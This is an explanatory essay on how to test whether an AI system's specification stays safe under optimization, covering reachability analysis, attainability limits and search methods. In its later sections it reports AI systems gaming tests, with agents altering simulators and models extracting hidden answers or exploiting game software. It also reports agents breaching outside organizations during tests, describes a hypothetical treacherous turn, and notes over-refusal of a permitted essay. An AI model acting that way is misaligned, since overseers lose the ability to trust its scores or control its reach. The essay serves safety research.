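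An error in weighing rarely does as much damage. It can lead to the worst reachable outcome only if that outcome is on the Pareto frontier. Cross and colleagues find that this is possible but requires a feasible set with a rather unnatural shape. With Plans 1 to 5, for example, an optimizer whose specification counts output in favour and harm against will never choose Plan 4, because Plan 5 is better. An optimizer using the reversed formula chooses Plan 4 and loses all 1,000 points.

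If only one attribute has the wrong sign, testers also need to know how that attribute varies with the others. In the production example, the plans with the most output are also among the most harmful, so rewarding harm leads to the same choices as ignoring it. Errors can also combine, so testing them one at a time is not enough. With all five plans available, reversing the sign of harm alone loses no value, and reversing the sign of output alone leads to Plan 2, which is worth 19, but reversing both leads to Plan 4, which is worth nothing.

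A sign error could go unnoticed until deployment. On Plans 1 to 3, a system with the whole formula reversed still achieves 95 percent of the best possible value, so someone who watched it choose among those plans might well conclude that it was working.

### Errors that look small only to people

A person can describe each of the errors so far in a sentence. But as Wentworth pointed out, an edit that seems small to a person may not be small to a machine. To the owner of the guarded building, "the building is secure" and "the cameras show that the building is secure" are nearly the same request, but they are very different for a system that can control the cameras.

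Another participant replied that machine learning seems good at learning which things are similar, since trained systems recognize images well and hand-written rules for the task would be fragile. Wentworth answered that a system can predict images accurately even if its measure of similarity differs from people's. He accepted that vision models with richer training data would probably learn something close to the human concept of a tree. He did not expect the same for values, where nobody knows how to confirm that a person and a machine are using the same concept.

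*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme version of the problem, which Wentworth presents as his understanding of Yudkowsky's view, not as his own. In that version, nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into the AI system's internal concepts, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. If that were true, testers could not rely on any edit in human language to resemble the errors inside the system.

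Short of that extreme, testers can introduce errors where real ones would arise. If designers wrote the specification by hand, testers can change its weights, signs and clauses. If a system learned the specification from data, testers can train it again with different raters, different examples or a different random starting point, and compare the outcomes selected under each version. The comparison can reveal differences that nobody would have thought to write down.

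Comparing retrained versions will miss any error they all share. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps and judge them by what they lead to, one common method of learning rewards treats expected later reward as reward itself, even with unlimited data. Every retrained version would then make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like robustness. To find that error, testers have to think of it themselves and include a corrected version in the comparison.

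## Working out which outcomes the optimizer could reach

The examples so far listed the optimizer's options: three production plans, then four, then five. Testers of a real AI system have no such list, so they have to estimate what the system could bring about, and their estimate will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. How much they can trust the check depends on whether the estimate includes outcomes the system can't reach or omits ones it can.

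### Estimates that are too large or too small

Engineers who certify aircraft controllers and similar machinery use a method called *reachability analysis*. They begin with all the states the machine might start in, then work out every state it could enter in one short time step, whatever its controls do and whatever disturbances occur within stated limits. They repeat the calculation from this larger set until they have covered the period that interests them. If no unsafe state turns up, the machine cannot enter one during that period, as long as the engineers' model of it is right.

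Engineers can rarely compute the exact set of reachable outcomes, so they often use a simpler shape that contains it. Suppose the device that controls a room's temperature and humidity starts with the room at 20 degrees and 45 percent. In an hour it can heat the room by 2 degrees, raise the humidity by 10 percentage points, or divide the hour between the two. Within five hours it can reach 30 degrees or 95 percent humidity, but not both. An engineer who works out the two ranges separately and combines them gets a rectangle with twice the area of the true set. Suppose a piano in the room will warp at 28 degrees and 75 percent humidity. That point lies inside the rectangle, but the device would need seven hours to reach it, four for heating and three for humidity.

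The rectangle is an *over-approximation* because it contains every reachable outcome and some unreachable ones. An *under-approximation* contains only reachable outcomes, but not all of them. Lists of known outcomes and sets of simulated runs are both under-approximations. If the engineer simulates a thousand runs in which the device divides each hour at random, most will leave the room fairly warm and fairly damp, and perhaps none will put all five hours into humidity. A bad outcome in a faithful simulation is a real danger, but states that no run visited could be bad even if every simulated outcome is fine.

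### When a pass can be trusted

Engineers call a pass on an over-approximation *sound*, because whatever is true of every state in the larger set is also true of every state in the real one. A sensitivity check may not give this guarantee. Suppose the optimizer can carry out only Plans 1 to 4, but testers include Plan 5 in their model as a precaution. With a weight of 0.9, they calculate that the optimizer will choose Plan 5, which is worth 1,000, so they approve the specification. The real optimizer can't carry out Plan 5, so it chooses Plan 4, which is worth nothing.

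The testers went wrong by judging only the highest-scoring outcome in their set. The 2e limit avoids this mistake because adding outcomes cannot make e smaller. With Plan 5 added, the limit is 200, which is true of the real set but too loose to be very useful.

A tighter method uses both kinds of estimate. The testers pick one outcome they know is reachable, say Plan 1, and examine every outcome in the larger set that the altered specification scores at least as high. The optimizer's choice must be among these, because it would never choose an outcome that scores lower than Plan 1. With a weight of 0.9, Plan 1 scores 21, Plan 4 scores 100 and Plan 5 scores 1,100. Plan 4 is unacceptable, so the specification fails, whether or not Plan 5 is possible.

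Including plans that the optimizer can't carry out causes false alarms. If it can carry out only Plans 1 to 3, testers who include Plan 4 will reject a specification that would have caused no loss. This happens more often as the set grows, and testers who used the safest set, everything that physics allows, would reject almost any specification.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can predict exactly what a system smarter than people will do, since anyone who could predict its decisions could make them too, and would be just as smart. The proof is weak, because someone who runs a copy of a program can predict its decisions without understanding any of them. Even if the conclusion were true, it would not rule out reachability analysis, which needs only a set that contains the system's action. Yampolskiy also quotes other writers who think physical law can exclude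 some outcomes, such as an arbitrarily smart system turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Limits like this are dependable but leave many outcomes open. For example, physics permits someone to burgle a building while its cameras show a false picture, so testers who want to rule that out need facts about the particular system and building.

### Verifying an AI system against a model of the world

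*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use such a model to help establish that an AI system is safe. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* either proves that the system meets the specification within the model or puts a limit on the probability that it fails to. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the safety specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.

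A safety specification, unlike the value specifications discussed so far, sets a condition that a system can satisfy completely, such as keeping the probability of an accident below some level, so the system has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. In its simplest form, it also requires every outcome in the set to meet that condition, which makes a pass on an over-approximation sound.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can give this kind of assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Even a good test record is reliable evidence only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and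 start to behave more aggressively around them.

World models can be more or less trustworthy, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from 0 to 5:

- at level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data;
- at level 1 the model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect;
- at level 2 it is a learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature;
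- at level 3 it consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited;
- at level 4 it comes with a proof that it is a *sound abstraction* of physical law;
- at level 5 no model is necessary, because the safety specification covers every possible world.

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that includes every change the real system could undergo, and it may also include impossible ones. Engineers already write careful models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that writing models by hand may not be feasible for an AI system that deals directly with people, the economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

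People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. In the room with the piano, the model would allow for the owner opening a window at any moment or never. This avoids predicting what the owner will do, but it enlarges the set of reachable outcomes. If the model allows for a human operator doing anything, every system whose safety depends on the operator being sensible will fail the test.

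One objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. The first of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this guaranteed probability falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps. Calculating it also requires knowing ε, which includes the chance that the modelers left something out, and the objection is about that chance.

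Their second reply is that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This doesn't show that a model accurate enough for verification is possible, because a verifier has to be right about every plan the system might choose, and a planner only about the one it chooses. People also might not be able to read an accurate model inside an AI system.

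Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to build a world model, but it does not make the resulting guarantee strong.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed this research with a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple originally led. The programme has since changed direction. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the verification work because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

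In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current director, Ammann, sets out the revised plan of May 2026. The programme originally hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training models to tools for mathematical modeling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects worth £22 million that will test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, though existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue.

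Software is a good place to start because a program's code largely determines what it can do. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system core that came with a proof of correctness and withstood sustained attacks by testers, even while running in a helicopter with people on board. The effort needed to write such proofs has risen steeply with system size, but AI may reduce it. If it does, it would be easier to build secure barriers around an AI system and so limit its reachable set. That would not by itself provide a model of what a general-purpose system could do to the people and institutions it deals with.

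### The price of not knowing what will be attainable

Designers usually write a specification before they know what the optimizer will be able to do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much they lose by not knowing this. It defines the *attainability* of an outcome as the highest probability with which a system that knows its environment could bring it about. Since the designers do not know the environment, the calculation averages this probability over all the environments they think possible.

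Marklund and colleagues also define a catastrophic result as one whose value, on a scale from −1 to 1, falls below a threshold somewhere between two reference points. The first is the expected value of a system that acts without any information. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the expected value of a very capable system with an arbitrary specification. Such a system would rearrange the world toward some meaningless end, and Marklund and colleagues assume that the result would usually be worth close to zero.

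A simple version of their model shows where the difficulty comes from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and knowing whether one is safe doesn't help predict whether any other is. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. After the designers finish the specification, one group is chosen at random, and the optimizer takes the highest-scoring outcome in it. Each outcome then has an attainability of one in a million.

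The designers don't know which group chance will select, so they have to get the top-scoring outcome right in a large share of the million groups. If they knew, they would need to get it right only in that one group. What they know about one group doesn't help with another, so the information they need adds up across the groups.

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues extends this to a broader class of cases. To stay above the threshold, the specification must contain at least this many bits of information about the intended value:

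bits ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome and t is the threshold. The baseline, q, is the average result of optimizing an arbitrary specification plus half the standard deviation of those results. The part in square brackets is roughly what it takes to get one group right, and 1/p is the number of groups. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of what is attainable.

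Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and p is one in a million. If every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, this baseline means that about one outcome in 2,700 is good. The term in brackets is 2.33 bits, so the specification needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs take up. If people supplied the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would provide at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million choices, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

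Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they are considering more extreme numbers. Their example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the record of everything the agent will observe. Any exact record is extremely unlikely to be attainable. If p were one in a trillion, the designers would need 2.3 trillion bits, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk but amounts to nearly 300 choices for every person alive.

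They also suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is harder to defend. It measures the length of one outcome's record, while the bracket in the formula depends on how rare good outcomes are. The bracket grows slowly as good outcomes become rarer: lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises it only from 2.3 bits to about 9. For the bracket to reach a terabyte, good outcomes would have to be rarer than one in a number with trillions of digits.

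Good outcomes could be that rare if every possible string of data counts as an outcome, since almost all such strings are noise. But then the outcomes' values are unlikely to be independent. If one record of a working grid is good, another that differs by a single sensor reading is probably good too.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this problem and address an extreme version of it in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into known categories, so that all outcomes in a category have the same value, but knowing the value of one category gives no information about the value of another. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable category. They argue that sorting outcomes this way may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If all outcomes in a category are attainable together or not at all, the category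 is no more attainable than a single outcome.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. For example, suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each with an attainability of one in a million. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the requirement remains 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, there is a 63 percent chance that the system can reach at least one, and the requirement falls below 4 bits.

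Real categories probably lie between these extremes, but some are very easy to reach. The energy company can almost always run its grid much as it did last year. If that counts as one category, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires hardly any information. The theorem therefore supports the claim of a prohibitive requirement only if even the broadest useful category is hard to reach. A safe specification could still be hard to write, because the theorem gives only a minimum and the true requirement could be far higher.

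Marklund and colleagues also describe how the grid's software agent might go wrong. Its specification rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid either change once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

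The factor 1/p is also a reason to model the reachable set before writing the specification. In the simple version with a million groups, designers who could first rule out 99.9 percent of the groups would need only about 2,300 bits. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting the optimizer's capability can also help.

### Why the set grows with capability

A reachable set that is accurate for one version of a system may be too small for the next. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article in an online encyclopedia, uses the example of an AI system that maximizes smiles. While the system is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well, and its developers are pleased. As it becomes more capable, it could instead give people heroin or produce vast numbers of tiny artificial smiling faces. These outcomes now score highest, although the specification has not changed.

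Arbital puts this in symbols by setting the value of not running the AI system at 0. A context disaster happens when

V(best plan by U in the early set) > 0 > V(best plan by U in the later set)

The set of reachable outcomes can grow because the system gains resources or because it can think of plans it couldn't before. Testers can record permissions, budgets and network connections, but they cannot easily list the plans a smarter system would invent.

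The article replies to an objection it attributes to the philosopher John Danaher, who suggested that developers could test an AI system rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. The article compares this to sampling one barrel to learn about another. The samples are informative if the barrels are alike, but a more capable system has options that its earlier version lacked. Fixing the failures that appear in testing may not help either, because the pressure that caused them can produce others that nobody has blocked.

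The article also describes a *treacherous turn*, in which a system realizes that its developers would object to its goals and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Such a system's observed behavior would be a poor guide to what it could do, because the system would be choosing what to reveal. The article gives arguments for these possibilities but does not measure how likely they are.

Two cases from 2026 give more direct evidence that developers can underestimate reach. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined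 the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests were misconfigured, so the breaches may be due more to human error than to remarkable ability, but the cause matters little for a sensitivity check. If testers assume that agents can't reach outside organizations when they can, the testers' list of reachable outcomes is incomplete.

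The OpenAI case also shows that the set of reachable outcomes depends on how many copies of a system are running. Testers who had studied only one isolated agent would not have examined what hundreds could do together.

These cases cannot show how often developers underestimate reach, since tests in which the barriers hold are rarely reported. The developers had also given the agents cybersecurity tasks, which involve looking for ways into computer systems. An agent that schedules meetings might never look for such openings, although they could still be within its reach.

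### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Decision theorists faced a similar problem decades ago. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), accepted that people cannot consider every possibility in full detail, even when planning a picnic. In his theory, they use a *small world*, a simplified description in which each possibility stands for many more detailed ones. He admitted he had no rule for choosing a good small world and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience.

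Small worlds are riskier when an optimizer chooses the outcome. Suppose the testers of the building's security system list "the cameras show a quiet night" as a single outcome. That entry covers both nights when nothing happened and nights when thieves emptied the building while the cameras showed a false picture. If chance determined which happened, the testers could value the entry by its average, which would be high because burglaries are rare. But the security system may be able to control which happens. If letting the thieves in costs slightly less and the specification rewards low costs, the system will let them in every time. The testers therefore have to value each entry by the version the optimizer would choose.

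Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), study how people should revise their beliefs when they discover a possibility they had not considered. In their theory, a state of the world specifies what would follow from each available action. With two actions and two possible consequences there are four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. They propose that such a discovery should leave the relative probabilities of the old states unchanged. If someone gave A 60 percent and B 40 percent, and then gives a newly discovered C 10 percent, they should lower A to 54 percent and B to 36 percent. The rule does not determine how much probability C should get.

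Testers can apply this rule to their beliefs about errors in the specification, but not to their predictions of what the optimizer will choose. Suppose they think the weight on harm is equally likely to be 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.3. If the optimizer can reach only Plans 1 to 3, it has a 60 percent chance of choosing Plan 1 and a 20 percent chance of choosing each of the others. When the testers discover Plan 4, their beliefs about the weight need not change. But the optimizer will now choose Plan 4 at the two lowest weights, so the chance of it choosing Plan 1 falls to 40 percent, Plan 2 stays at 20 percent and Plan 3 drops to zero.

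In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø add a catch-all entry for consequences that a person cannot yet describe. The person can give this entry a probability and a value to express how likely an unpleasant or welcome surprise seems. Testers could likewise add "something else" to their list of outcomes as a reminder that the list is incomplete, and set aside some probability for it when deciding how cautious to be.

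Adding "something else" to the list of outcomes does not help testers tell a good specification from a bad one. The entry describes no particular output or harm, so neither the specification nor a human judge can score it. If the testers assume that it is disastrous and that the optimizer will prefer it, every specification fails. If they assume that the optimizer will ignore it, the verdict is the same as before they added it.

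The entry becomes useful if the testers can establish a limit on everything it covers. Suppose a spending cap or a physical barrier prevents any plan, including those nobody has thought of, from doing more than 50 units of harm. With a weight of 0.97, no plan's score can then be off by more than 1.5, so the loss cannot exceed 3. The testers don't have to imagine the missing plans, but they need good evidence that the cap or barrier will hold against the system they are testing.

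## Searching for the outcomes a flawed specification would choose

Testers who know which outcomes an optimizer can reach still have to find the ones a flawed specification would score highest. They can list candidates themselves, run an optimizer on the specification, or have AI models write difficult test cases. Each method misses some outcomes, but the methods don't always miss the same ones.

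### Listing outcomes by hand

In 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI system should try to keep getting better at compressing what its senses record. Compressing data means storing it in fewer bits, which is possible when the data has a pattern. For example, someone who discovers the law of gravity can replace a long table of planetary positions with a short formula. Schmidhuber expected this goal to lead a system to do science and create art.

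In the discussion after his talk, Yudkowsky suggested a much easier way to score well. The system could build a device that encrypts a long, regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key, then reveals the key. Until then the stream looks like noise, so the system needs about a billion bits to store a billion-bit stream. Afterward it can store just the key and a description of the pattern, in perhaps a few hundred bits. Each round therefore earns nearly a billion bits of compression without teaching anyone anything, and the system can repeat it forever.

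Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* uses this case to illustrate the mistake it is named for. Designers consider some options, see that the specification scores a good one highest, and conclude that an optimizer will choose it. But the optimizer considers more options, and one of them scores higher and is much worse. Unlike a context disaster, this can happen without the system gaining any new abilities, because the designers may have considered only some of the options it could already reach, as Schmidhuber did.

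Arbital suggests that people overlook such options because they look for normal and attractive ways to meet a goal. A single anecdote can't establish this. But Yudkowsky found the flaw before the session was over, so a second person trying to break the proposal may help.

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky explains why the overlooked outcome is likely to be strange. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. The system that maximizes smiles, for example, would make its artificial faces microscopic so that more of them fit. In edge instantiation, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme of what is possible, far from the examples the designers had in mind. When testers make their lists, they can ask what the specification leaves unconstrained and imagine each of those features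 at its limit.

If designers forbid one strange outcome, the optimizer may find another. In Yudkowsky's example, designers ask an agent to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop, because its specification gives more points for more water. They forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds small machines that build other machines, and these flood the workshop. Next they give full marks for four buckets of water and nothing extra for more. The agent keeps refilling the cauldron anyway, because this raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Yudkowsky and Arbital call the option that an optimizer turns to when its preferred one is forbidden the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

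The production example shows when a ban works. Suppose Plan 4 comes in every size up to 1,000, with output always equal to harm, so every version is worth nothing. If the designers set the weight on harm at 0.97, each version scores 0.03 points per unit of harm. Banning the largest version makes the optimizer choose the next largest. Plan 1 scores 20.3, so the optimizer returns to it only once every version with more than about 677 units of harm is banned. Banning them one at a time would take hundreds of attempts, but capping harm at 600 would exclude them all at once.

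These examples show how people can miss an outcome, and two experimental studies of everyday problems give some idea of how often they do. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied the diagrams that engineers use to sort a system's possible failures into categories. The diagrams in the study covered why a car might fail to start and had between four and eight branches. The researchers varied the diagrams' content and layout, then compared people's estimates of how likely each kind of failure was.

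*Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what a diagram left out. If the ignition system is missing, for example, readers should conclude that the listed causes explain fewer of the failures. Adding detail also had little effect, but people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Testers reviewing a colleague's list of outcomes may therefore miss its gaps, and may worry more about a danger just because it has two entries.

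Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked whether people can list what they want. In three studies, participants named their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, but left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had named. A case study at a high-tech company, also described in the paper, produced the same results.

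The true share may be lower, since people may agree that an objective matters to them only because it sounds worthy. But these participants were thinking about their own lives, and those in the earlier study about cars. Listing what an unfamiliar optimizer might do, which neither study tested, is probably harder, although professional testers may be better at it than volunteers.

In three later experiments, reported in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested ways to help people list their objectives. People listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they received category names or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less. Using the methods that worked would take testers almost no effort.

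Adding testers would help a great deal if they overlooked different things. If each of ten testers had an independent 50 percent chance of thinking of the outcome the optimizer will choose, all ten would miss it about once in a thousand times. But if they miss it because it is strange, they will probably all miss it.

### Running an optimizer on the specification

An optimizer doesn't favor sensible plans, so it may find outcomes people wouldn't think of. Testers can train an agent on the specification in simulation and see what it does.

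Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote a true reward for each task and nine flawed versions in total. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and measured how well the agents did by the true ones. They made the agents more capable mainly by increasing the size of their neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

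As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agents began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes *phase transitions*.

In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars join, which slows the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks keep their cars stopped on the ramp. Suppose 30 cars are driving at 100 kilometers an hour, and one car joining them would slow everyone to 95. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the average speed is 3,000 divided by 31, or about 97, so the specification favors stopping it. With only 10 cars on the highway, stopping it would bring the average down to about 91, so the specification would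 favor letting it join. Training an agent only in light traffic would therefore not reveal the fault.

The true reward fell in three of the four cases where the flawed reward left out or replaced something the designers wanted, but in only one of the four where it merely got the weights wrong. It also fell in the ninth case, where the flawed reward measured speed on only part of the road. Nine cases chosen by researchers are too few to show which errors are worse in general. The results also depended on how the researchers made their agents stronger. When an Atari agent's reward put too little weight on smooth movement, its true reward did not fall as its network grew, but it did fall with longer training.

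Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards usually rose and fell together. The correlation was somewhat weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training but still high, even when training had done damage. So a high correlation between a specification and the intended value is poor evidence that the specification is safe to optimize.

Running an optimizer can also expose faults that exist only in the test. In *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, so they survived without flying or fighting. Testers who find such a bug need to check whether the real environment has a similar loophole.

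The agents in that study were tiny compared with today's leading AI models, which can read a task's instructions and think about how it is scored. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess program. When the models judged the program too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the software running the game to register a win.

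In June 2026, METR (2026) published a more detailed measurement after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR normally reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic agent software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

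| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

In this example, the specification is the task's automatic scoring, and the designers intended an honest solution. Sol's horizon is more than 20 times as long under the specification alone as it is when cheating counts as failure. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's abilities. Even the lowest could be too high, because cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success, or too low, if Sol could have honestly solved some of the tasks on which it cheated. METR adds that a test's prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

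Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest why stronger optimizers find such loopholes. Training reduces everything people want to a simple score, so very different answers can receive the same score. If the scoring checks only the final answer, a valid proof and an invented one may both earn full marks. The optimizer then tends to produce whichever is easier.

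Wang and colleagues sort the resulting exploits into four levels. A model may exaggerate surface features that raters like, such as length or flattery. It may take shortcuts in its reasoning, manipulate whatever is judging it, or alter the tests, logs or tools that produce its score. They hypothesize that models move up these levels as they become more capable. Testers cannot discover that a model would tamper with tools or test files if the simulation doesn't give it access to them.

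### Having models write the test cases

Testers can search for situations where a document like OpenAI's Model Spec gives contradictory or unclear guidance. They cannot run an optimizer directly on the document, because it doesn't give outcomes a numerical score. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to audit other models, on the grounds that models can now behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand.

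Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used AI models to search for such situations. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs. An assistant has to choose between following the instruction and serving the business well.

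The models also wrote versions of each request in which the user clearly favored one of the values. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and each answer was scored from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and looked closely at scenarios where it was at least 1.5, which for two models means scores at least 3 points apart.

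Zhang and colleagues reasoned that models trained on clear guidance should give similar answers, so disagreement may show where the guidance is unclear. To test this, they gave three AI judges the Model Spec and the answers from five OpenAI models. By majority vote, the judges found that all five answers broke the Spec, or might have, in 0.7 percent of scenarios where the models disagreed little and 9.7 percent of scenarios where they disagreed a great deal.

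If the models give very different answers and none is clearly acceptable, the Spec's requirements may conflict. For example, it requires models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid causing harm. When someone asks for risky information that has legitimate uses, a model may break the first rule by refusing or the second by answering.

The 9.7 percent figure depends on the judges, who agreed with one another only 68 to 77 percent of the time. If one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, the figure rises to 49.4 percent. Some of these failures may also be ordinary mistakes by the models, which would not indicate a flaw in the Spec.

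The search has two gaps that matter more here. Looking for disagreement misses problems on which all the models agree. Zhang and colleagues also checked cases of low disagreement and found one in which all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers argue that this breaks the Spec's rule about presenting any point of view. The models writing the scenarios also often refused to write about dangerous biology or chemistry, so the collection contains too few of the cases where a mistake could do the most damage.

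Zhang and colleagues also studied only the answers that twelve current models gave. An optimizer might choose an answer that none of them gave and that follows the Spec's wording perfectly but is still harmful.

Other projects generate scenarios to test the models instead of the document. *SpecEval* (2025) has models write prompts for each statement in a company's specification and judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 16 models, averaging 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's Spec. A newer suite by Guo and Wolfe has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Models helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed each. GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72 percent of them and GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent. Guo and Wolfe say the suite is small for such a broad document and consists of simple everyday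 requests without tricks.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) comes closer to a sensitivity check because it has an AI model attack the specification itself. Each specification formally describes what a software repair must achieve. The model tries to write a program that satisfies the specification but that anyone who had read the original problem report would call wrong.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If the designers add that every number in the input must appear in the output, the attacker can still satisfy the specification with a program that drops duplicates. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, but here testers can look for it before anyone uses the software.

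An automatic check determines whether the attacker's program satisfies the description, so the result does not depend on the attacker's report. This works well for software that a computer can verify, but most of the Model Spec has no equivalent check.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

If a search finds nothing bad, the specification may be safe, or the searcher may have been too weak or looked in the wrong places. For example, a person listing outcomes may miss strange ones, an agent with a small neural network may never learn to hold a car on a ramp, and a model that refuses to write about chemical weapons cannot test how the specification handles them.

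Anthropic gives a similar warning in a 2026 account of its own search for failures. The researchers deliberately looked for interesting failures, and many of the resulting scenarios contained details suited to the models they were working with. If another model failed less often, the researchers may not have found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

Combining search methods helps if they miss different loopholes. People can suggest loopholes that a weak optimizer would take a long time to find, and an optimizer can find ones that people would think too odd to consider. But if both rely on the same simulation, neither can find an outcome that the simulation leaves out.

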